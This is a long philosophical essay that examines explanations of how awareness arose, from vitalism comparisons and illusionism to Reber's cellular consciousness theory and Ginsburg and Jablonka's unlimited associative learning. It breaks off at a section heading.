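Many materialists think that awareness will stop seeming mysterious, because the same thing happened with life. In *Vitalism now*, Greco quotes a standard definition of vitalism as the view that living things differ fundamentally from non-living ones because they contain something non-physical or obey different principles. Vitalists had evidence for this view. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg, and each cell grew into a complete, though smaller, larva. Driesch knew of no machine that could be cut in half to make two working machines, so he concluded that something non-mechanical was guiding the embryo. Biologists now explain such results by the signals that cells exchange and the genes that those signals switch on and off.

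Strawson calls this a "very tired objection". He replies that one must first separate life from experience, since many living things are also aware. Biologists can use chemistry and physics to explain life apart from experience. If a machine copied a child atom by atom, they could explain in detail how the copy breathed, digested and grew, but they could not explain its experience in these terms at all.

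He adds that the two puzzles have different histories. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, many thinkers were content to regard animals as physical machines apart from their experience, which puzzled these thinkers as much as it puzzles people today. The problem of life became pressing only later and then went away.

Chalmers explains why consciousness might differ from life. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions of life, such as growth and reproduction, and their doubts faded when biologists found mechanisms that do. The hard problem remains even if mechanisms perform all the brain's functions.

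Dennett answered by inventing a vitalist who talks like Chalmers. This vitalist grants that biologists can explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but complains that these are the easy problems and that life itself remains unexplained. Most people would say he has failed to see that life consists of these things. Chalmers replied that the vital spirit was proposed only to explain what organisms do, so it could be dropped once there was a better explanation. Experience, he argued, is itself one of the things that need explaining, so it cannot be dropped in the same way. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, sides partly with Dennett, finding merit in the analogy and recommending scepticism about arguments that experience is irreducible.

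Chalmers's distinction is a good one, so materialists cannot simply predict that consciousness will be explained as life was. But Strawson's case depends on the conviction that experience *could not* come from matter that has none. Driesch had a similar conviction about embryos, and an experiment to support it. The history of vitalism shows that something may seem clearly impossible only because no one has yet thought of how it could happen.

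Viruses give another reason to take the comparison with life seriously. The philosopher Michael Tye argues that awareness must be either definitely present or definitely absent. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness through the Looking Glass*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that many people in the nineteenth century would have said the same of life, because they thought living things had a vital force that a thing either has or lacks. Biologists no longer believe in this force and are willing to call viruses borderline alive. Mariscal's *Life* notes that life is still difficult to define without controversy, and that most people ignore the marginal cases or accept that the boundary is vague.

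Tye answers that the cases are different. People could give up the vital force because it never existed, but it would be absurd to say that feeling never existed. The review of his book responds that nobody has to say this. Life was still real after people gave up the vital force, and experience might be just as real after they stop thinking of it as something extra and non-physical.

This is a fair reply to Tye, but it shows only that a concept that seems sharp can turn out not to be. Biologists worry little about whether viruses are alive because the answer would add little to what they already know. A virus carries genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and cannot reproduce outside a cell. But a biologist who knew everything an earthworm's nerves did might still wonder whether the worm felt anything.

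Some writers would drop that question. McGill University's *When the History of Science Sheds Light on the Philosophy of Mind* suggests that "What is consciousness?" may fade as "What is life?" did, once researchers have separated its components. SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness semanticism* (2022) discusses a bolder proposal by Jacy Reese Anthis, who recommends that scientists study particular capacities, such as telling stimuli apart or evaluating them as good or bad, and leave the general question alone. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the Australian philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith instead tries to make sense of living activity in terms of physical processes, cognition in terms of living activity, and experience in terms of cognition in a metabolising body. The comparison with life would be much more persuasive if someone completed the last step.

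### Accepting a basic law

Explanations in physics end in basic laws, so perhaps the explanation of awareness does too. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson suggested this in his commentary on Strawson, proposing that fundamental laws might lead from certain complex arrangements of unconscious matter to consciousness. The reviewer wonders whether this is anything more than brute emergence.

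The British philosopher C. D. Broad had worked out the idea in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could easily perceive atoms. If ordinary mechanics governed chemistry, the archangel could work out the exact structure of ammonia without ever encountering it, but not what it smells like to humans. For that he would need a separate law, which Broad called "trans-ordinal" because it connects properties at one level of organisation with those at a higher one. People could discover such laws only by observing the higher-level things.

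Broad thought that chemistry might need laws of this kind as well, because as far as anyone then knew, the properties of silver chloride did not follow from those of silver and chlorine. Within two years physicists had used quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms, and chemistry soon looked much less emergent. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin later argued that this success, more than any philosophical objection, brought down Broad's school. However, quantum mechanics did not explain the smell of ammonia. Strawson calls Broad's theory the most ingenious attempt he knows to avoid attributing experience to basic matter, but says, without giving details, that it fails in the end.

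Chalmers revived the approach in 1995. He pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so they added electric charge to the list of basic properties and looked for the laws that govern it. He proposed treating experience as basic too, and looking for the "psychophysical laws" that would connect it to physical states.

Chalmers calls his position a kind of dualism. A materialist holds that once all the physical facts are in place, nothing else is needed for a trout to feel the hook. On Chalmers's view, a world could have the same physical facts and no pain, if it lacked the psychophysical laws. Materialists therefore need to rule out such laws, and can't simply assert that there are none. *Pereboom's Robust Non-reductive Physicalism* argues that one recent version of physicalism can rule them out only by stipulation.

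In his 1959 paper *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart objected to basic laws that would connect an experience with an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons. He thought such laws would be unlike anything else in science, where basic laws normally concern simple things.

A law linking brains to awareness would have had nothing to act on for more than three billion years of life on Earth, until the right animal evolved. This may also seem odd, but it is less of a problem. Physicists first made element 118 this century, and the laws that govern its decay already held before then. But those laws are general and already applied to every other element. A law that applied only to brains would have had no earlier applications, and its only effect would be to produce awareness at the point where materialists needed it.

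A defender can reduce the oddity by making the law simpler and more general. Chalmers speculates that experience goes with information. On this view, a mouse has simpler experience than a human because it processes less information. He asks whether even a thermostat might have extremely simple experience. Making the law more like the rest of physics therefore extends awareness to more things and brings the theory closer to panpsychism. If a defender confines the law to animals with the right sort of brain, awareness can begin late in evolution, but Smart's objection applies in full.

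### Explaining the belief in experience

Illusionists argue that what seems to need explaining does not exist. The British philosopher Keith Frankish set out the view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), building on Dennett's work. He accepts that people see tomatoes and complain when they are injured, but denies that their states have a further private feel that no description of brain processes could capture. On his account, brains monitor their own activity and represent it in a simplified way, which leads people to judge that they have such feels. Science then has to explain these judgements, which is an easy problem in Chalmers's sense because judging is something that brains do.

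People often use the word "illusion" in a much weaker sense than Frankish does. The biologist Jerry Coyne has said that consciousness is an illusion, but in *An unenlightening disquisition on consciousness*, a 2016 post on his website Why Evolution Is True, he finds it "pretty uncontroversial" that consciousness is real because everyone experiences it.

Strawson calls the denial of experience the strangest thing in the whole history of human thought. His main objection, which he made to Dennett, is that if something seems to hurt, it does hurt, whereas a straight stick can look bent in water without being bent.

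An illusionist will reply that "seems" has two meanings. It may mean that something feels a certain way, and then Strawson is right. But it may also mean that a person is disposed to judge something, as when it seems to a chess player that her king is safe. In that sense it can seem to people that they have private feels when they have none. Strawson's objection relies on the first meaning and illusionists use the second, so it does not show that they contradict themselves. It does show how much they ask people to give up, since someone with a toothache has to believe that nothing is going on beyond the damage, the reactions to it and the judgement that it hurts.

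The philosopher Georges Rey, who accepts that he is an eliminativist about experience, has long told Strawson that every argument for the existence of experience assumes what it sets out to prove. Strawson replies that demanding an argument without that assumption is equally question-begging. Rey also points out that Strawson himself rejects free will, although almost everyone feels that they have it, and asks why experience should be any harder to deny. Strawson admits that his only answer has been that the two cases are of a completely different order.

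Strawson also accuses materialists who think they have explained experience of denying that it exists. Saying that one thing is really another does not normally mean denying that it exists. But Strawson thinks that anyone who describes pain entirely in terms of its function has left the pain out, and so is denying it without admitting it. William Lycan, one of these materialists, objected that this depends on the highly contentious claim that nobody could ever specify the nature of experience in other terms. Lycan is right that this claim needs an argument, because without one Strawson has shown only that the two of them disagree about what experience is.

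Illusionists also argue that if neuroscientists could fully explain why people insist that they have private feels, without mentioning any such feels, then people would insist on this whether or not they had them. Their insistence would then be poor evidence that they do. This is a serious difficulty for Chalmers, who holds that a zombie would write the same books about consciousness. It is less serious for identity theorists and for Strawson, who can say that the brain processes behind the insistence are themselves experiences. But nobody has the full explanation yet. Illusionists still have to show how a brain could come to represent a property that nothing in the world has, and why people keep believing in it after being told that the belief is false.

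A trout probably makes no judgements about its own experience, so under illusionism it would not have the illusion of felt experience. Nervous systems that register injury and react to it are very old, whereas brains that misrepresent their own workings would be a separate development and may be recent and rare. Neither would be the origin of awareness in the sense of felt experience, because illusionism holds that felt experience does not exist.

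### What stays brute

Identity theorists need no law linking neural firing to feeling, but they cannot point to anything in the physics that explains why one process is pain, another an itch and a third not felt. Papineau would say that there is no more to explain here than why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. He would be right if the identities are true, so the position depends on the evidence for them. So far, that evidence favours them over dualism but not over Strawson's version of the same identities.

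Those who rely on the comparison with life hope to explain awareness without accepting any brute facts. If they are right, someone will eventually understand awareness as well as biologists understand growth. So far they have a precedent and a research programme, but neither provides the reason Strawson asked for.

Defenders of basic laws openly accept the law itself as a brute fact. They are the only ones of the four who accept Strawson's description of the problem but reject his solution, which means giving up the claim that physical facts settle everything. Illusionists need no brute fact about experience, since they think there is no experience. They only have to explain a mistaken belief, which is an ordinary task for psychology, but to accept their answer, a person must be able to doubt that a burn has ever hurt in the way it seems to.

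## Whether an earlier or smaller step needs less explanation

Nobody can yet explain why the firing of neurons should hurt. The problem might seem smaller if the first awareness was so faint that hardly anything new had to appear, or if it began in single cells, billions of years before brains. Some nineteenth-century evolutionists thought that awareness could not have had a beginning, because evolution only rearranges what already exists.

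### Why evolution seemed to need awareness from the start

The American psychologist William James vividly stated their argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), though he did not accept their conclusion. He wrote that evolutionists never need anything new as long as they deal only with bodies. The atoms that once drifted in a nebula now form brains, and a complete history of brains would only be an account of how the atoms came to be arranged this way. But feeling does not look like an arrangement of atoms. When it arrives, "an entirely new nature seems to slip in", and the history is no longer continuous.

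James accused two leading evolutionists of pointing out this break and then ignoring it. Herbert Spencer wrote that a unit of feeling has nothing in common with a unit of motion, yet he claimed to have traced evolution "without break" from bodily life to mental life. The physicist John Tyndall called the passage from the physics of the brain to consciousness "unthinkable", but saw in matter the promise of every form of life, including mental life.

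Spencer tried to explain how consciousness first appears by calling it "nascent". He argued that an animal has to bring many stimuli together to respond to them, so signals from different parts of its body must pass through a common centre. They can't all pass at once, so they pass in quick succession. He called this succession of changes the "raw material" of consciousness, which becomes nascent as instinct develops. James compared the signals to people entering a theatre through a turnstile, and he could not see why consciousness should result from such a succession.

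"Nascent" means not quite born, so it seems to name a stage between existing and not existing. James called this a "verbal quibble" and compared it to the excuse of the girl in Frederick Marryat's novel *Mr Midshipman Easy*, who pleaded that her illegitimate baby "was a very small one". He argued that if something of a new kind appears, continuity is broken, however little of it there is.

James concluded that a consistent evolutionist has to put consciousness at the origin of things, with a speck of it attached to every atom. He called these specks "mind-dust" but rejected the idea, because he did not believe that many small minds could add up to a larger one. In a footnote, he accepted that new mental states emerge when the right conditions occur together in a brain, but he left open how or why this happens.

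In *Body and Mind with Other Essays*, the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford had already defended the conclusion that James rejected. In an 1874 lecture, he described two routes a signal can take from the eye to the hand. It can go almost straight through the base of the brain, as when someone reacts automatically, or take a longer "loop-line" through the cerebral hemispheres, as when someone deliberates. Cats have less of this loop-line than humans, and simpler animals have less still. Clifford could find no place in this series for "so enormous a jump" as the appearance of a fact entirely separate from physical facts.

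He therefore ascribed something like consciousness even to an amoeba. He also thought living matter had come from non-living matter by continuous physical processes, so "in order to save continuity in our belief" he supposed that some inconceivably simple mental fact accompanies every motion of matter.

Part of this argument depends on the fact that nobody can say where awareness began. This doesn't show that there was always some awareness, just as our inability to name the year Latin became French doesn't show that the Romans spoke a little French. The rest depends on Clifford's view that mental facts are separate from physical ones. He thought that the two run in parallel and never affect each other, so no change in an animal's body could have brought about the first feeling. Materialists who hold that a feeling is a bodily process have no reason to accept this view.

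The Spectator objected in January 1878 that Clifford had extended a series further than the evidence allowed. There may be many gradations between human consciousness and whatever a sea squirt feels, but they give no reason to continue the series into inorganic matter, since feeling may grow fainter along the series and then stop. The magazine also noted that the human body contains plenty of material, such as hair and the surface of the skin, with no known connection to feeling.

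### Sight as a counterexample

Animals that see are descended from organisms that could not, yet nobody infers that the first cells saw a little or that the nebula that formed the solar system had a trace of sight. If evolution required everything new to have been present from the start, sight, flight and digestion would all have to be as old as the universe.

A defender of continuity can find an answer in James's description of how bodies evolve. Sight, as a function of eyes and brains, never needed a new nature. A patch of cells with a light-absorbing pigment lets an animal tell light from dark. If the patch sinks into a pit, shadows at its edge show the light's direction, and if the opening narrows, an image forms. At each stage, cells do the same sorts of things as before, but in a new arrangement. Someone who understood the cells and the light could work out what the animal could detect.

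This history does not explain the felt side of seeing, such as how red looks. But that felt side is itself awareness, so it cannot be an independent example of something that began without a precursor of its own kind.

This is a good answer, but it no longer relies on evolution. The defender has no objection to sight having a beginning, because sight follows from the arrangement of the parts. The supposed problem with awareness is that it doesn't. Strawson argued this without mentioning evolution, and his argument would be just as strong if someone had quickly assembled the first feeling animal from chemicals.

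James did find support in the history of science, because he thought the demand for continuity had shown "true prophetic power" across large parts of it. But biologists explained sight by showing how cells that cannot see make up an eye, without needing to find atoms that see. Materialists can therefore take at least as much encouragement from that history as believers in mind-dust can.

Gradual causes can also have abrupt effects. James himself mentioned that blowing harder and harder into a tube makes the note louder until it suddenly jumps an octave. He used this example against Spencer's theory that feelings are sums of smaller feelings, but it also shows that nervous systems could evolve slowly without everything that depends on them evolving slowly too. It doesn't show that awareness could arise this way, because the higher note is still only vibrating air.

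### Reber's sentient cells

The psychologist Max Velmans, in *The Co-Evolution of Matter and Consciousness* (2007), divides theories of the origin of awareness into two groups. In "discontinuity theories", awareness emerged when matter reached a certain stage of evolution. In "continuity theories", there was no such stage. The psychologist Arthur Reber defends a discontinuity theory with arguments for continuity. He thinks awareness began so early that every animal has inherited it.

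In *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind*, Reber (2016) traces his theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness, to a small green caterpillar that he watched eating his basil. It seemed to be choosing where to chew next and how large a piece to take, and he kept feeling that it was conscious. The theory takes as an axiom that any organism has the foundations of mind if it has flexible cell walls, is sensitive to its surroundings and can move itself about. This excludes plants and fungi, which have rigid cell walls and don't move around, but includes bacteria. Reber believes that there is something it is like to be a bacterium.

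The first condition fits badly with biology, because animal cells have only a membrane, while most bacteria have a fairly stiff wall. In *Beginnings* (2016), the cognitive ethologist Carolyn Ristau questions the condition about movement. She finds no convincing argument that awareness had to begin in cells that move themselves, since cells in a moving environment would do just as well.

Reber's main reason for starting so early is what he calls the "Emergentist's Dilemma". Anyone who thinks that brains produce minds has to identify which features of the brain do so, and then explain why a nervous system should suddenly produce a mind when it crosses some threshold of complexity or forms the right connections. He finds no satisfactory explanation in the work of neuroscientists such as Gerald Edelman and Antonio Damasio, who each attribute consciousness to particular brain systems.

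Reber compares such theories to a Sidney Harris cartoon. He describes two scientists at a blackboard covered in mathematics except for one blank spot, and one of them points to it and says, "And then a miracle happens." In Harris's drawing, the miracle is written on the blackboard as a step in the proof, and one scientist suggests that the other should be more explicit about it. The drawing suits the comparison even better than Reber's description, because the scientist is asking for the missing explanation, and a smaller miracle would still need one.

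Yet Reber admits that his own theory also calls for a miracle, "but it's a very small one". James had mocked this excuse, in the same words, 126 years earlier. Reber prefers his miracle because he expects it to be far more tractable than the ones other theorists need. A cell is much simpler than a brain, but James's complaint was that the amount of awareness makes no difference, and a faint feeling in a bacterium is as much a new kind of thing as a toothache.

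Reber thinks the miracle loses most of its mystery once people stop treating awareness as something added to an organism. He argues that certain kinds of living matter come with experience, just as mass comes with gravity and atomic nuclei come with the strong nuclear force. Ristau replies that physicists investigate forces and do not simply accept them as inherent in matter. In *Reber's caterpillar offers no help*, the ecologist Carl Safina (2016) points out that physicists can detect and measure gravity, but nobody has detected feeling in a cell.

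A further problem with the analogy is that a cell consists of molecules, which Reber thinks have no experience, whereas the forces of physics may be basic. If experience is "inherent" in cells but not in their molecules, he still has to explain how the molecules make up something that feels. Alternatively, he could accept a brute law connecting cells with experience, like those of Broad and Chalmers, or ascribe experience to the molecules too and become a panpsychist.

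### The dispute over the small miracle

Most of the published commentaries on Reber's article made some version of this point. Velmans wrote that every discontinuity theory requires the same kind of "miracle", wherever it puts the beginning of awareness. Awareness that first appears in flexible, mobile cells still appears suddenly. He suggested that the only way to avoid the miracle may be to treat consciousness as primal, as physicists treat matter and energy.

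In *Consciousness and evolutionary biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2016) did not see how tracing awareness back to primitive organisms made its emergence much less of a miracle. One could even argue that it makes awareness harder to explain, because a bacterium has fewer features that might account for feeling than a brain does. A brain has specialised parts, billions of connections and activity that differs between waking and dreamless sleep, any of which might turn out to matter.

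Reber thinks the hard problem rests on a mistake about what minds are, in which people reserve the word "mind" for a late, complicated set of abilities and then look for the point where that set first appears. In *No help on the hard problem* (2016), the philosopher Derek Ball replied that uncertainty about the cutoff cannot be the main source of the problem. Someone who identifies pain with a particular brain process has already chosen a cutoff, and one can still ask why that process hurts. Likewise, even if bacteria have feelings, one can ask why they feel as they do, "rather than some other way or no way at all".

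Reber might borrow Papineau's answer that identities need no explanation. But Ball noted that this answer, if it works, would work for any physicalist. Awareness in the first brains would then be no more mysterious than awareness in the first cells, and Reber would lose his reason for tracing awareness to the first cells.

Mallatt and Feinberg (2017), in *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life*, rejected the demand for an early origin. They argued that many new features emerge in living things, and that consciousness could be one of them. In their theory, it arose in the nervous systems of the first vertebrates and arthropods.

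They are right that being new doesn't by itself count against a feature. But for the usual examples of new biological features, such as sight, biologists can show how the feature follows from the parts. Until someone does this for awareness, the many other new features show only that awareness could have appeared late, not how it did.

They also argued that Reber's reasoning, if applied to life, would rule out life having evolved step by step. In *Sentient plants?*, Reber (2018) replied that life of course "blinked into existence", though probably through prebiotic functions accumulating until they reached some threshold. He expects origin-of-life researchers to work out how, and cites John Sutherland's group, who made precursors of nucleic acids from hydrogen cyanide, hydrogen sulphide and ultraviolet light. He claims only that awareness emerged once, with the first living things.

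This reply weakens Reber's case against the neuroscientists. If chemical functions could accumulate until they produced life, neural functions might accumulate until they produced awareness. As Strawson and Chalmers both stressed, explaining life does not explain experience. Reber can say that the origin of life is less mysterious because chemists are finding out how the parts of a cell formed, but he still needs to explain experience, which he accuses others of failing to do.

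### What single cells can do

Mallatt and Feinberg also complained that Reber had offered too little evidence that cells are conscious. He agreed that his first article contained little, and in 2018 he listed what single cells can do. The list begins with Herbert Spencer Jennings's experiments from 1906, which Reber considers compelling evidence that the single-celled *Stentor* learns to avoid things. It also includes an experiment showing that the gut bacterium *E. coli* prepares to digest the sugar maltose when it meets another sugar, lactose, but does not prepare for lactose when it meets maltose.

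Reber calls this "genuine learning". However, Mitchell and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2009, described it as a response that the bacteria evolved because lactose usually comes before maltose in the gut. If so, natural selection produced the anticipation over many generations, and no single bacterium had to learn anything.

Other abilities do belong to individual cells. As Safina explains, a bacterium swimming towards food has to compare the concentration of a chemical now with what it was a moment earlier. This is a simple form of memory, and Reber thinks that an organism could not do such things without awareness. But human bodies do similar things without it. A person's pupils narrow in bright light, although the person feels neither the signal nor the movement. Reber could say that the cells in the reflex have small feelings of their own that the person does not share.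 No observation of what the cells do could confirm this or rule it out, so observing what bacteria do cannot settle whether they have feelings either.

He makes a stronger point when he asks his critics for a principled reason why experience should require a nervous system. Safina answers that destroying certain parts of a brain destroys the mind, whereas a person can lose every limb and keep it. This is strong evidence that human awareness depends on the brain, though it does not rule out feeling in the cells of a severed arm. It also shows that a body full of living cells is not enough for the sort of awareness a person has, so even if all cells feel, something else has to happen before an animal does.

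### The later theory

Reber has since developed the theory with the biologists František Baluška and William Miller. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, published in late 2023, Reber, Miller and colleagues wrote that all living things are conscious and that nothing else is. They no longer require a conscious system to move or have flexible walls. It now needs a boundary membrane, a way to take in and assess information across the whole cell, and a memory it can use.

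Reber excluded plants from conscious life in 2016 and was agnostic in 2018, when he speculated that they might have given up awareness because it used too much energy for an organism that stays in one place. The 2023 paper counts them as conscious, arguing that evolution rarely discards useful traits and that anaesthetics affect plants. Changing a theory's boundaries may improve it, but none of these three positions followed from an account of why cells feel. The revisions therefore support Ball's earlier warning that there is little reason to trust a cutoff without an explanation of why awareness should begin there.

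The paper again challenges those who think awareness came late to explain how birds could have been the first sentient animals if their ancestors were "dumb as rocks". It also concedes that "we have our own emergentist's dilemma". It suggests that awareness in a cell depends on several things working together, including the cell's internal skeleton, its membrane sensors and its exchange of molecules with the outside. This is a list of candidate mechanisms, much like the lists of brain regions that Reber had criticised.

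Reber and colleagues add that photosynthesis, colour vision and flight all had precursors in ancient microbes, and they expect the same of awareness. But the precursor of flight was not itself flight, and a pigment that absorbs light does not see. If awareness is like these traits, its precursor in the first cells need not have been awareness either. Gwen Broude (2016), in *Still wondering how flesh can feel*, made a related complaint about the original article, arguing that continuity of mind across species needs a defence and that Reber makes it look more plausible by minimising the differences between species.

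The later theory also faces the combination problem, as panpsychism does, because it describes a human mind as an "aggregation" of the awareness of individual cells. Reber's rivals avoid this problem.

### What an earlier start would change

Velmans later remarked that discontinuity theorists all agree that awareness emerged at a particular point and "merely disagree about which point". He is right as far as the explanatory gap is concerned. Any reason why some physical processes are felt might apply to a cell or to a brain, but giving awareness an earlier date does not provide such a reason.

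Reber's theory has the advantage of requiring awareness to begin only once. If awareness evolved separately in vertebrates and arthropods, as Mallatt and Feinberg believe, it began at least twice. But the same explanation might cover both origins, just as one set of optical principles explains eyes that evolved independently. Two origins would be harder to accept than one only if each needed its own unexplained principle.

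An early origin might also be easier to investigate. In his first response, Reber defended the "small miracle" by saying that it moves the problem to a far simpler scale, and even Ball thought that studying simple organisms might be a good method. Biologists may one day know everything that happens inside a bacterium, which they could not hope to know about a human brain. But a bacterium can't report what it feels, so researchers can't compare activity that it notices with activity that it doesn't, as they can with human brains.

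A smaller step would explain more if the stages before it were already partial forms of awareness, as a shallow pit of light-sensitive cells is a partial eye. Spencer meant "nascent" to name such a stage, but he never described what it would be like for a creature to be only partly aware. Making the first feeling fainter does not create a partial stage, because a creature that feels anything, however faintly, is already aware.

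Reber's theory would change the history of animals most of all. If he is right, no animal was the first to feel, and the question of whether a fish or an insect feels pain has the same answer for every living thing. Biologists would have to explain how a mixture of chemicals without experience became a cell that had it, and how the cells of a worm came to share one experience. They would no longer look for the origin of awareness in the Cambrian.

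## When animals are thought to have become aware, and the evidence

Most biologists who study the origin of awareness date it much later than Reber does. They pick a feature that some animals have and bacteria lack, find out which animals have it, and use the family tree of animals to estimate when it evolved. Depending on the feature, they conclude that awareness began around the start of the Cambrian (more than 500 million years ago), much later in mammals and birds, or perhaps only in humans. They must also explain why an animal with that feature would feel anything, and so far they have all needed an extra assumption to do so.

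### Mapped senses and layered brains

The psychiatrist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt, who rejected Reber's early date for awareness, look for it in the anatomy of brains. Their paper *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (2020) describes three levels that evolved in turn. The earliest living things had no neurons. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 580 million years ago, and some evolved simple "core brains" like those of today's earthworms, which regulate digestion, set the level of arousal and produce rhythmic movements. By their account, awareness followed between 560 and 520 million years ago, evolving separately in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects and crabs, and in cephalopods such as octopuses and squid.

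The brains of these three groups contain maps of what the animal senses. Neighbouring points on a fish's retina send signals to neighbouring points in its brain, which preserves the layout of the scene. Touch and hearing have their own maps, and the maps combine deeper in the brain. Other circuits mark things as good or bad, and signals pass back and forth among all these regions.

Feinberg and Mallatt think animals with only a core brain lack awareness because they consider such animals entirely reactive. A roundworm can follow a scent trail to food, but if it loses the trail, it can only search without a target. An animal with a map of its surroundings could head for where the food should be.

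Feinberg and Mallatt rely on what they call "two fundamental assumptions" to infer feeling from anatomy. The first is that an animal experiences a unified image of its surroundings if mapped signals from several senses converge in its brain. The second is that an animal has good and bad feelings if it shows complex operant learning, which means learning from the consequences of its own actions. Only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods met both conditions. Feinberg and Mallatt then looked for other features these groups share, such as many types of neuron and mechanisms for selective attention, and added them to their list of features that create consciousness.

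The anatomy therefore isn't independent evidence that these animals are aware. Feinberg and Mallatt used the two assumptions to decide which animals were aware, and only then compared the animals' brains. The assumptions may be true, but someone who doubts that a crab feels anything will doubt them too.

Feinberg and Mallatt argue that awareness is a case of weak emergence and that no scientific explanatory gap remains. They list six features of emergent phenomena in general, including many interacting parts, levels that influence one another, and more than one route to the same result. Complex brains have all six to an extreme degree. They conclude that awareness needs only more of the ordinary emergence found elsewhere, and that such a large increase merely looks like a difference in kind.

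Feinberg and Mallatt show that maps and feedback loops emerge from neurons as liquidity does from molecules, which few people would dispute, but they don't show that a feeling follows from the maps and loops. They rely on their two assumptions for that. Emergence alone isn't enough, since weather systems are among their own examples of it and hardly anyone thinks a storm feels anything.

They also think that life accounts for the personal side of experience, because every organism has its own body and so can have its own perspective. This may explain why a trout's pain would belong to that trout and no other, but not why the trout feels pain at all. They agree that being alive is not enough for feeling, since on their account many living things feel nothing.

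Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, restates the theory with some changes. He adds velvet worms to his list of animals that feel, and he now calls animals with simple nervous systems "presentient", such as amphioxus, a fish-shaped animal about five centimetres long with perhaps 20,000 neurons in its brain. Its single front eye is probably too simple to form an image, and it darts away when something touches its snout. In 2020 Feinberg and Mallatt had classed such animals as not conscious. Feinberg now places them between sensing and feeling, but he doesn't explain what it would be to have only part of a feeling, and neither did Spencer when he used the word "nascent".

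Feinberg accepts that what he calls an "experiential gap" remains. He illustrates it with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the brain processes behind colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves, she learns what colours look like. Feinberg says a person can have this knowledge only by being a brain that produces the experience. This is a good explanation of why Mary could not learn it from books, but it relies on the premise that certain brains produce experience, which is what Strawson wanted materialists to explain.

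### Unlimited associative learning

The Israeli biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for awareness in how animals learn. Their method comes from research on the origin of life (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020, *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*). The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti listed capacities that most scientists agree are together enough for life, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. He then looked for one capacity that could not have arisen without all the others, and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on endlessly varied changes, as organisms do with DNA. Researchers can ask when unlimited heredity began without first agreeing on what life is.

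For awareness, Ginsburg and Jablonka list eight capacities:

- sharing information widely across the brain
- combining separate features into objects
- selective attention
- representing the world and the body
- holding information together over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
- acting through a body
- telling oneself apart from everything else

They think that one kind of learning requires all eight. In associative learning, an animal learns that one thing predicts another or that an action has a certain result. Ginsburg and Jablonka call it unlimited when an animal can form so many associations that it could never exhaust them in its lifetime. This kind of learning has five features:

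- Compound stimuli: the animal can learn about a pattern of features, such as a particular colour with a particular smell.
- Novel stimuli: the pattern can be one that triggers no reflex and that the animal has never linked with reward or harm.
- Second-order conditioning: once the animal has learned that a pattern predicts food, it can learn that something else predicts the pattern, and so build up chains.
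- Trace conditioning: the animal can learn even if the signal ends before the reward or harm arrives.
- Flexible values: the animal quickly changes its response when something good turns bad, or the reverse.

Suppose a bee finds sugar on blue flowers that smell of jasmine, but something bitter on blue flowers without the scent and on yellow flowers with it. Neither the colour nor the smell alone predicts sugar, so the bee has to learn the combination. Suppose it can learn a combination it has never met before, even if the flower disappears a few seconds before the sugar arrives. If it can also learn that a certain vibration predicts the flower, and soon stops landing once the flower turns bitter, it has shown all five features.

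The sea slug *Aplysia* learns in a more limited way. If an experimenter repeatedly follows a touch on its siphon, a small fleshy spout, with a shock to its tail, the slug learns to pull in its gill more strongly at the touch alone. This is associative learning, but the touch is a single simple stimulus, and the slug already pulled in its gill a little before any training. Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that such animals lack unlimited associative learning. Birch and colleagues call this very tentative and note that pond snails have shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes.

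On present evidence, they attribute the full set of abilities to most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. But researchers have usually tested the abilities one at a time. Rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have passed several tests separately, but Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that combined second-order and trace conditioning with compound stimuli. In bees, the evidence on compound patterns comes from vision and the evidence on second-order conditioning comes from smell, so two more limited mechanisms might explain the results. A more recent article, *How bumblebees manage conflicting information seen on arrival and departure from flowers*, lists trace conditioning, one of the abilities in the set, among the things bees can do.

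Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In one experiment, octopuses learned from electric shocks not to attack a red ball but kept approaching white ones. *Designing Brains for Pain* reports that Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory counts this as unlimited associative learning, but objects that a simple circuit whose signals run in only one direction could explain the result. The two balls also had the same shape, so an octopus could have told them apart by brightness alone, without learning a combination of features.

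Even if an animal clearly has all five abilities, concluding that it feels anything requires a further step. Birch and colleagues take this step when they say that the eight capacities are together sufficient for experience in living organisms, given the actual laws of nature. They present this as a hidden consensus among researchers, not as something they have derived. They also set zombies aside, because their claim concerns only the actual world.

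The claim can therefore help date the origin of awareness, but it can't help us decide between materialism and its rivals. Both an identity theorist and someone who believes in a basic law linking brains to experience could accept it. Birch and colleagues point out that even a panpsychist could, though a panpsychist would think the list includes far more than awareness needs.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, make the stronger claim that the brain processes behind these capacities *constitute* minimal experience, which is an identity claim. They also concede "some gap" between experience and any description of behaviour, cognition and neural activity. An identity theorist can consistently say both things, as Papineau does, but then the evidence about learning only helps to show which process the experience might be.

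An animal that fails the tests may still be aware. Newborn babies cannot yet show unlimited associative learning, but Jablonka and Ginsburg consider them aware because they already have the kind of brain that evolved for such learning. This sensibly includes babies, but it also means that, even on this theory, awareness depends on how the brain works rather than on the learning itself. Researchers therefore need to know which brain processes are essential.

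### A moving body in a stable world

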